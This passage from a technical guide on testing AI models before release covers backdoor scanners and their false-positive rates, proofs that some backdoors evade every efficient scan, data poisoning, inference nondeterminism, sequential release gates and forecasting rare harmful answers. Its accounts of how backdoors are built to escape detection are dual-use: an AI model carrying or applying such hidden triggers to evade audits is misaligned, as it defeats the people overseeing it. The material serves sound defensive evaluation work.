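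That approach works best when the trigger has a meaning, because a varied set of test prompts may then include something near it. The researchers made this more likely by asking for a few groups of prompts close to their triggers. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to rely on a broad enough collection. Triggers with a meaning can also be hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the misbehaviour, managed to recover such triggers for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

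A team can also block a trigger when someone uses it, without identifying it first. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for adapters. It uses 40 ordinary prompts to find the 5% of places in the adapter where activity varies least, and sets a threshold for spikes there. Once the adapter is in service, LoRAScan refuses any prompt that causes an unusually sharp spike in those places. It gives no verdict on the adapter before release. Across 75 backdoored adapters, it refused 98.49% of prompts with a trigger and let through 96.59% of those without one.

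### What a few clean models can establish

In their final forms, neither Khilar's scan nor Bullwinkel's flagged any clean models, but Khilar's was tested on only 6 and Bullwinkel's on 13. By the formula for clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 39% for Khilar's scan and 21% for Bullwinkel's. A platform that screened 1,000 clean models with Bullwinkel's scanner might therefore see anywhere from no false alarms to about 200. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models without a flag.

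Those models would also have to resemble the ones the team expects to screen. Khilar's two false alarms appeared only after the test included clean models trained differently. The correction then passed on a group of the same size, so it needs a test on fresh models. One of Bullwinkel's 13 clean models came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

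In LoRAScan, Obidov and colleagues set the scanner's threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary prompts would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution. In the test, the scanner refused 3.41% of 12,475 clean prompts, a false-positive rate about 34 times the planned one.

### Backdoors that no efficient scan can detect

Better engineering could improve all these scanners, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect in some models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the model's decision on any application by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

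They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models that have it from honestly trained ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results, which differ in what the auditor can see.

Any training procedure can be given a backdoor that an auditor cannot detect if they can only submit inputs and read the answers. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. No feasible amount of behavioural testing will therefore find an input that triggers the backdoor.

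The result that limits weight scans gives the auditor the complete model and its training data. It covers random Fourier feature networks, which have a single hidden layer and classify an input x by the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ from a normal distribution and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, but otherwise follows the training procedure correctly. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the decision.

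The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Detecting the altered weights would amount to solving one of these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof instead assumes that finding a faint pattern in random data is hard.

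These results apply to every efficient scan of these networks, including scans not yet invented. A scan that flagged backdoored models noticeably more often than clean ones would distinguish the two groups, which the theorem rules out. An efficient scan's sensitivity must therefore be almost equal to its false-positive rate. If it flags 1% of clean models, it will flag about 1% of backdoored ones, so its result gives the auditor almost no information.

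The full-access proof covers networks far simpler than language models, so it does not show that a language model's weights can hide a backdoor this well. Khilar cites two results from 2026 that extend the idea, one to pretrained image models and one to a class of deep networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

### When the attacker can only poison the data

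In all of these constructions, the attacker chooses the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker's model to learn but too hard for a defender to learn.

The attacker labels training examples according to a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and the model learns from them. If the attack succeeds, the model also responds as the attacker intended to new inputs, with and without the trigger, so the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source could run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient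 procedure to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the hard rule to new ones.

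The main difficulty for a pre-release check is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model does not have. Kaneko states this limit and distinguishes reconstructing a known backdoor's rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, the defender obtained examples by searching the suspect model for likely triggers. This worked when the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but mostly failed with ten. The proof removes one theoretical obstacle to finding poisoned backdoors, but defenders still need a practical way to find the first examples.

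Khilar regards the weight scan's success as a practical example of Kaneko's result. Kaneko's proof does not cover the attackers who defeated the scan, because they controlled the training process as well as the data.

The value of a clean scan depends partly on who trained the model. A team that trains its own model on outside data mainly faces the risk of poisoning, which a scan has a reasonable chance of detecting. A team that downloads finished weights from a stranger can't rule out a backdoor built to escape scanning. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a team paying another company to run a standard training procedure supply the random numbers and require proof that the company followed the procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach does not cover cases where the company also designs the training.

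## Getting the same verdict twice

If a team repeats a check on an unchanged version and gets the opposite verdict, it can't tell which verdict to act on. File scanners mostly avoid this problem because they follow fixed rules. Behavioural tests are more prone to it because the tested system's answers can vary, and so can the scores a language model gives them.

When a team runs a test again, three things may repeat:

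- **The output, bit for bit.** The model produces exactly the same text.
- **The distribution of outputs.** The texts differ, but each kind of answer appears about as often as before. For example, a refund agent might refuse a certain invalid claim in 97% of runs both this week and next.
- **The verdict.** The gate reaches the same decision, whether or not the texts match.

A release gate needs only the verdict to repeat. Identical outputs guarantee the same verdict if the scoring is also fixed, but different outputs can earn the same verdict too, because an agent can word a correct refusal in many ways. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between identical outputs and stable meaning.

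The verdict on a single prompt often changes between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request 20 times under different settings. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, while none of the requests about self-harm varied that much.

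### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). This should produce the same text every time, but in Larsen's test 5% to 12% of requests still changed label over five runs at temperature zero. The judge caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model.

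Much of the remaining variation probably comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it then gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

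A language model adds up thousands of numbers to produce each token, and small rounding differences in those sums can change which token it picks when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of one model on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. After such a flip, the two texts can become very different, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

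Many engineers have blamed the changing order on parallel processing. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, does many additions at once, and the order might depend on which finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, gives a different main cause. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same result each time. The order changes between requests for another reason:

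1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together.
2. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes, because this is faster.
3. A different division means a different order of addition, and therefore different rounding.
4. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

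One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many others are sending requests at the same time. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no single user controls that set.

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives each request the same result at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Without batch-invariant kernels, the model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

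Making the kernels batch-invariant required a fixed order of addition in three operations. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. Ordinary kernels may divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, or some other number of parts, depending on how much work the GPU has. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

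The fixed order takes longer. On one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The lab had done little to optimise this code. A team might accept a 60% increase in running time for its tests but not for its customers. The tests would then use different kernels from the live system, so an exact match in the tests would not mean that customers receive the same texts.

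### The same model on different hardware

Batch-invariant kernels make outputs repeat on one type of machine with one version of the software, but a different GPU may add the numbers in a different order. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They used three number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, and FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven. The precision of FP16 is between the two.

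The largest effect was on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, which means the best and worst setups differed by at least 17 points. In FP32, the accuracy was the same on every setup. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Individual answers may have changed there too, but gains and losses tend to cancel out over more problems.

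A gate that compares two versions on 30 problems could therefore reverse its verdict just because one version ran on a different machine. Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 for a single greedy run, or sampling several times and reporting the average with its uncertainty. They also built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but does the arithmetic in FP32.

More digits make flips rarer but can't eliminate them, because some near-ties always remain. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two most probable tokens at each position. At about one position in 100, the top token was no more than about 10% likelier than the next, and at about one in 10,000 it was no more than 0.1% likelier. Cutting the rounding error to a tenth therefore cuts the number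 of flips to about a tenth.

Long answers have more chances to diverge. At one flip per 1,000 tokens, a 100-token answer diverges about 10% of the time, and a 5,000-token chain of reasoning does so more than 99% of the time. This helps explain why the reasoning models in Yuan's experiment were the least stable.

Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. They counted the problems for which greedy decoding gave different text on at least two of the GPU types.

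| Method | Problems with different text, across 12 combinations of model and problem set |
|---|---|
| Standard 16-bit arithmetic | 31% to 100% |
| LayerCast: 32-bit arithmetic | 0% to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse: 32-bit arithmetic in a fixed order | 0% in 11 combinations, 0.08% in one |

ReproFuse, the team's own set of kernels, ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Its 0.08% divergence rate came from a single problem, on which all three GPUs still gave the same final answer. The remaining difference came from the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. The figures for standard arithmetic overstate the problem for a release gate, because a single different word counts as a divergence even if the answer is correct.

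### What to record

To reproduce a verdict, a team needs a record of everything that could change it.

| What to record | An example of what can change |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, tool definitions and complete prompts | A prompt template inserts the current date |
| The test set, with the judge model and its instructions | A second judge labels the same answers differently |
| Scanner version and rule list | A new rule flags a file that used to pass |
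| Temperature, other sampling settings, seeds and number of runs | A higher temperature produces more varied answers |
| Number format, serving software, kernels and batch size | Server load changes the order of addition |
| Type and number of GPUs | Another GPU uses different kernels |

The date in the first row is a real example from Llama 3.2, whose prompt template inserts the date into the model's instructions. Runs on either side of midnight therefore use different prompts. Cooper and colleagues found that the change of date alone could cause different GPUs to give different text for up to 37.6% of prompts, where the text would otherwise have matched. A team should therefore hash the complete text that reaches the model, because the template's hash stays the same when the date changes.

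The same software version can run different kernels, because some programs time several options on the local machine and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three types of GPU, it chose the same option on all three in only 3 of 9 cases. Repeating the search on one machine changed the choice in 1 of 9 cases. The team has to record the chosen options or fix them in advance.

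The choice of judge also matters. Larsen found that 32% of requests to one model received more than one label with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, compared with 27% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A team that rents a model through an online service may not be able to get some of this information. Joshi and colleagues point out that a provider may replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI introduced a code called a system fingerprint to help customers notice changes, but it promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. The team can at least store the fingerprint, the date and every answer, so that it can score the answers again even if it can't reproduce them.

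For an artifact scan, the record only needs the file's hash, the scanner's version and its rule list. The rule list is essential because a new rule can change the verdict on an unchanged file. Qin and colleagues, who built the DITTO scanner, found that an attacker can hide a dangerous function behind a code in pickle's extension registry, a table that existing scanners did not track. A file that uses this trick might pass today and fail after the next update. Both verdicts would be correct under the rules at the time, so a team should rescan the files it already uses whenever the rules change.

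DITTO is a special case because a language model makes its final classification, so its verdict could vary even with the same file and rules. Qin and colleagues ran it three times, and it caught every malicious file each time. For any one file, however, three matching verdicts are compatible with a chance of up to 63% that another run would differ. DITTO is deterministic only if the team also fixes the language model, its instructions and its arithmetic. A simpler solution is to store each verdict with the file's hash and reuse it until the rules or the language model change.

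### What identical runs can hide

Joshi and colleagues object to making identical outputs the goal. A language model assigns probability to many possible answers, and greedy decoding reveals only one of them. Suppose a model's answers to a certain prompt are harmful 1% of the time when sampled, but its greedy answer is safe. A team using greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels can run the prompt 1,000 times and get the same safe answer each time, learning no more than it would from one run. With 300 independent samples, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

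By the same arithmetic, a user who requests 16 answers to that prompt has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

In their safety experiment, Joshi and colleagues compare one greedy answer to each harmful request with a set of eight sampled answers, which counts as harmful if any of the eight is. The harmful share rises from 6% with greedy answers to 32% with sampled sets for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3% to 28% for a small model trained from DeepSeek-R1. In the caption, they attribute these results to "our simulations", so the figures are better read as an illustration of the argument than as measured rates for these models.

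The comparison also combines the effects of sampling and of having eight tries. A model with a 5% chance of answering any request harmfully would give at least one harmful answer to about 34% of requests over eight tries. Most of the gap could therefore come from the extra tries, and a single sampled answer might be hardly more dangerous than a greedy one.

Larsen's measurements are consistent with this. The models fully complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1.0, the most random setting tested, where they did so 3.0% of the time. Larsen suggests their answers may have become less coherent. But the labels also became less predictable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that received more than one label over five runs rose from 5% at temperature zero to 24% at temperature 1.0. A test at temperature zero might therefore estimate the average rate of harmful answers fairly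 well and still miss many of the requests that sometimes succeed.

How much this matters depends on the settings the deployed service uses. Chat products typically sample their answers, so a greedy test covers only some of the answers customers receive. If the service also uses greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, the 1% answer will never appear for that exact prompt, although a reworded prompt might still produce it.

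A team can also make sampling repeatable. The software chooses tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. With batch-invariant kernels and a recorded seed for each run, the team can draw the same 300 varied answers each time it repeats the check. This makes the verdict repeatable but no more accurate, because another 300 seeds might produce a harmful answer when the first 300 did not.

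Joshi and colleagues accept that some work requires exact repetition, including audits, debugging and regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose a refund agent pays the wrong customer. An engineer who can replay the conversation exactly can remove one instruction or tool result at a time until the error disappears. Without exact replay, the error might disappear only because the model produced a different token. Exact replay also makes some regression tests very sensitive. If an update to the serving software should not change the outputs, a single different token shows that it has.

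### Stable verdicts from varying outputs

Exact replay can't show whether a new version is good enough, because changing the weights or prompts is supposed to change the outputs. The gate has to produce a stable verdict from outputs that vary.

Software engineers call a test flaky if it can pass or fail without any change to the code. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. Even a low rate per test adds up. If a release must pass 200 independent tests, and each has a 1% chance of failing a sound release, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, so the gate would block about 87% of sound releases.

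One common remedy is to repeat each failed test and count only those that fail twice. This cuts the share of sound releases that are blocked from 87% to about 2%, but it makes intermittent faults easier to miss. A test that catches a fault in 30% of runs would now catch it in only 9%.

Another remedy is to collect several answers to each prompt and use the most common label. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the label from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. At higher temperatures, three answers raised agreement to about 95%. A majority vote is a poor rule for serious harms, though, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in five would pass a vote of three about 90% of the time.

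AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's framework for testing agents, instead sets a minimum pass rate and allows three verdicts. It runs the agent repeatedly and computes a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a minimum of 85%, the same observed pass rate of 90% can lead to different verdicts:

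| Successful runs | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An inconclusive result means the evidence is too weak to decide and the team needs more runs, which a plain pass or fail wouldn't show. But the team can't keep adding runs and recomputing the interval until the verdict is clear. Each recomputation is another chance of a false result, so the overall error rate would exceed the stated 5%.

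### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets a team check the results after every run. It compares two possible pass rates and stops once the results favour one strongly enough. For example, a team might want to pass versions that succeed 95% of the time and fail those that succeed only 90% of the time. It might accept a 5% chance of failing a version at 95% and a 10% chance of passing one at 90%.

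The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. The score is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the results would be at a 90% pass rate than at 95%.

- Each failure adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693.
- Each success adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.
- The version fails when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89.
- The version passes when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

Five straight failures bring the score to 3.47 and end the test with a fail, while four would leave it at 2.77, just below the threshold for failing. A version passes after 42 straight successes. One failure counts as much as about 13 successes, so a version with one early failure needs 55 successes to pass.

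On average, the test takes about 119 runs for a version at 95% and 115 for one at 90%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 221.

The error rates also determine how often the verdict will repeat. The following figures use Wald's approximations and assume independent runs.

| True pass rate | Chance that the version passes | Chance that two tests disagree |
|---|---|---|
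| 97% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 92.8% | 56% | 49% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 85% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The verdict is reliable for versions that are clearly good or clearly bad. For versions with rates between 90% and 95%, it can be close to a coin toss, however carefully the team records its settings. The team can narrow this range by choosing two rates that are closer together, but halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

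Wald's test stops once it reaches a verdict, which suits a release gate, but a monitor in service has to keep running. The test also requires independent runs, so forty-two successes on one prompt are evidence only about that prompt.

A suite of such tests has the same problem as the 200 flaky tests. With 50 scenarios and a 5% error rate for each, the suite would fail 92% of versions that succeed exactly 95% of the time in every scenario. AgentAssay compensates by requiring stronger evidence as the number of scenarios grows. With 50 scenarios, the most suspicious result must meet a 0.1% error rate instead of 5%. Wald's test would then require ten straight failures, instead of five, to fail a version.

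### What AgentAssay found

AgentAssay can also compare a new version with the old one. The new version fails if the drop in its pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team chose in advance. It passes if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of the minimum size. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Bhardwaj's formula gives about 471 runs of each version to detect a drop from 95% to 90%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop.

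This can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if one run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15. The runs in the AgentAssay experiments were much cheaper, at about three cents each, or $227 for all 7,605. They covered five language models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code).

Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78% in all three kinds of task, compared with nearly half in the earlier example. The saving was probably larger because the agents' pass rates were far from the boundary, which makes the test end sooner. In the earlier example, the test would finish after 42 runs instead of 221 for an agent that never failed, a saving of 81%. A team whose agent's pass rate is close to the minimum can expect to save much less. Bhardwaj's worked example, which compares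 pass rates of 90% and 80%, is also too optimistic. It gives an average of 34 runs for a version at 80%, but the formula gives about 54.

AgentAssay can get more information from each run by turning the record of what the agent did into a behavioural fingerprint, a short list of numbers describing, for example, which tools it used and how its output was structured. A statistical test then compares the fingerprints of the two versions. In the experiments, this detected 86% of changes in a setting where comparing pass rates detected none. But a changed fingerprint may not be a fault, since an agent that learned to check an order before refunding it would also have one. A detected change should therefore send the version for review rather than block it automatically.

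Bhardwaj also reports savings of 100% for tests that analyse recorded runs instead of making new ones. The recordings can answer questions about the version that produced them, such as whether it broke a rule the team has just written. If the team changes the agent's prompt or model, the old recordings can't show what the new version would do, so the team has to pay for new runs.

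## Judging behaviour on inputs nobody can list

Even a repeatable result covers only the inputs tested, and users will send many others. How far the result extends beyond those inputs depends on the kind of check.

A structural check can establish that a property holds for every input, but only if the property is narrow. A team that loads weights only through Safetensors knows that loading the weights file cannot run code, whatever users later ask, but learns nothing about the model's answers. A behavioural test can measure a broad property, such as whether an agent refunds the right customers, but only on a finite sample of conversations. A monitor covers whatever inputs occur, including ones nobody foresaw, but only once the system is in use. Some monitors can block a harmful action before it takes effect, while a statistical monitor can detect a change only after enough results have accumulated.

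### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and its team has run 10,000 independent tests without a failure. By the 3/n shortcut, the failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would produce 3,000 failures a day. The service handles 10,000 requests, as many as the team tested, about every 86 seconds.

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests show a failure | Failures per day in use |
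|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1 |

A failure that occurs once in a million requests has only a 1% chance of showing up in the test, but users would encounter it about ten times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Ten failures a day hardly matter if they are needless refusals, but they might if the system is giving out working instructions for a poison.

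Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. These would cost $90,000 at three cents a run, the price in Bhardwaj's experiments with AgentAssay, and $15 million to $45 million at the $5 to $15 a run that Bhardwaj estimates for a complex agent. If a judge model scores the answers and wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000, it would produce about 3,000 flags, and people would have to read them all before the team could call the run clean.

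### The classic argument about rare failures

Engineers who write aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs, because the testing would take far too long. The strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows a continuously running function less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines would still need 34 years. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at this level but also states that very high reliability is very difficult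 to demonstrate this way.

Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. The first, "reliability growth" modelling, records how often failures appear as engineers find and fix faults, then extrapolates the improvement. They find that it still requires too much testing. The second is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that one can work when another fails. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million runs. But Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates. Measuring the joint failure rate directly would take the same 3 million clean runs that redundancy was meant to avoid.

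The same reasoning applies to a language model with a safety filter. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000 on its own test set. Multiplying the two rates gives one harmful answer reaching the user per million requests. If the answers that get past the model's training are also the hardest for the filter to catch, it might miss 10% of them, and the true rate would be one in 10,000.

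Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly conclude that the reliability critical software needs is often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

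A short calculation shows how modest they can be. Suppose the team starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 10,000 clean tests, the next 10,000 requests have about an even chance of containing no failures. For a full day of 10 million requests, the chance is 0.1%. These figures rest on a pessimistic starting assumption that gives very little weight to tiny failure rates. A team with good independent reasons to expect a low rate could justify more confidence.

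The argument therefore depends on how little the team knows, because it treats the system as a black box and each test as a pass or a fail. It also assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of real ones, that the judge recognises every failure and that the system stays the same. If any of these three assumptions is false, the tests usually support a weaker claim. For example, if the judge catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises by a quarter.

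The argument also does not rule out measuring reliability when the target is less strict. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, maintains that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them. A service that handles 1,000 requests a day and can tolerate one failure a month needs a failure rate below about one in 30,000. Showing that it meets this target takes 90,000 tests without a failure, which would cost $2,700 at three cents each.

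### Extrapolating from near misses

When a language model refuses a harmful request, the chance of a harmful answer may have been one in ten or one in a billion, but a pass/fail score would be the same in both cases. In the Anthropic study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each request and call it the elicitation probability. Software can calculate the probability of one particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities, without generating any answers.

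They then estimate how bad the worst request will be in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues estimate this factor from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and assume that the trend continues. In this example with invented numbers, the factor is three quarters:

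| Requests, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

No request in this test came close to reliably producing a harmful answer, but a set of 100,000 requests is forecast to contain one that produces a harmful answer about once in 49 tries.

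To test the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models in the main experiment, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

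These experiments mostly tested for one fixed harmful text. Counting every harmful wording requires generating answers, which takes much more computation. In a smaller experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method gets more information from each test than a clean count does, but it assumes a trend where data are missing. In the experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and extrapolating from 10,000 tests to one day of the service's traffic already requires that ratio. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, so their method does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. Some failures, such as the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor,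 produce no near misses, so the trend would not reveal them.

### Proving a property for a whole region of inputs

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a chosen region, including inputs that no sample contains. One simple method passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers.

Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever a small network's score, y, is above zero:

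h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The bank wants to be sure it will approve every applicant with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. In that region, h₁ is between 0.5 and 1.1, and h₂ is between 0.5 and 0.9. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the bank will approve them all. The proof covers every possible applicant in the region, even though nobody has run the network on any of them.

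The lowest score in the region is 0.3. The method gives 0.1 because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which no single applicant has. If the bank had required a score above 0.2, the method would have failed to prove that the region meets the requirement, even though it does. Dividing the range of x₁ into four and checking each part separately raises the bound to 0.25, which is enough for the proof. But this takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each of 20 inputs into four would create about a trillion parts. Errors in the bounds also tend to build up from layer to layer.

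With a language model, choosing the region and the property is hard too. In a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, replacing any one token gives about 980,000 prompts, and replacing any two gives about 460 billion. A proof for all of those would still not cover the same question asked in different words. The property also has to be exact, such as "the score is above zero", and "the answer does not help a poisoner" is too vague. A team could instead use the score of a classifier that detects harmful answers, but the classifier's mistakes would then carry over to the proof.

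Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on life-critical systems, argue that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. A trained network isn't designed this way, but the ordinary code around it can be. If a refund tool rejects any amount above the value of the order, nothing the model writes can produce a larger refund through that tool. A programmer can check those few lines of code for every possible input. This guarantee is also narrow, since the tool could still pay the right amount to the wrong customer.

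### Replaying real conversations

Whether an agent treats its customers properly is too broad a question for a proof, so a team has to test it on inputs that resemble real ones. Suppose 1% of the service's requests are in a language that the test leaves out, and the model fails on 1% of those. Users would encounter 1,000 failures a day, and more tests in the other languages would not reveal them.

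In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tests a new model on conversations that users had with an earlier one.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
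4. Score them for known kinds, using a language model with fixed instructions. The share of bad answers is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, score real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

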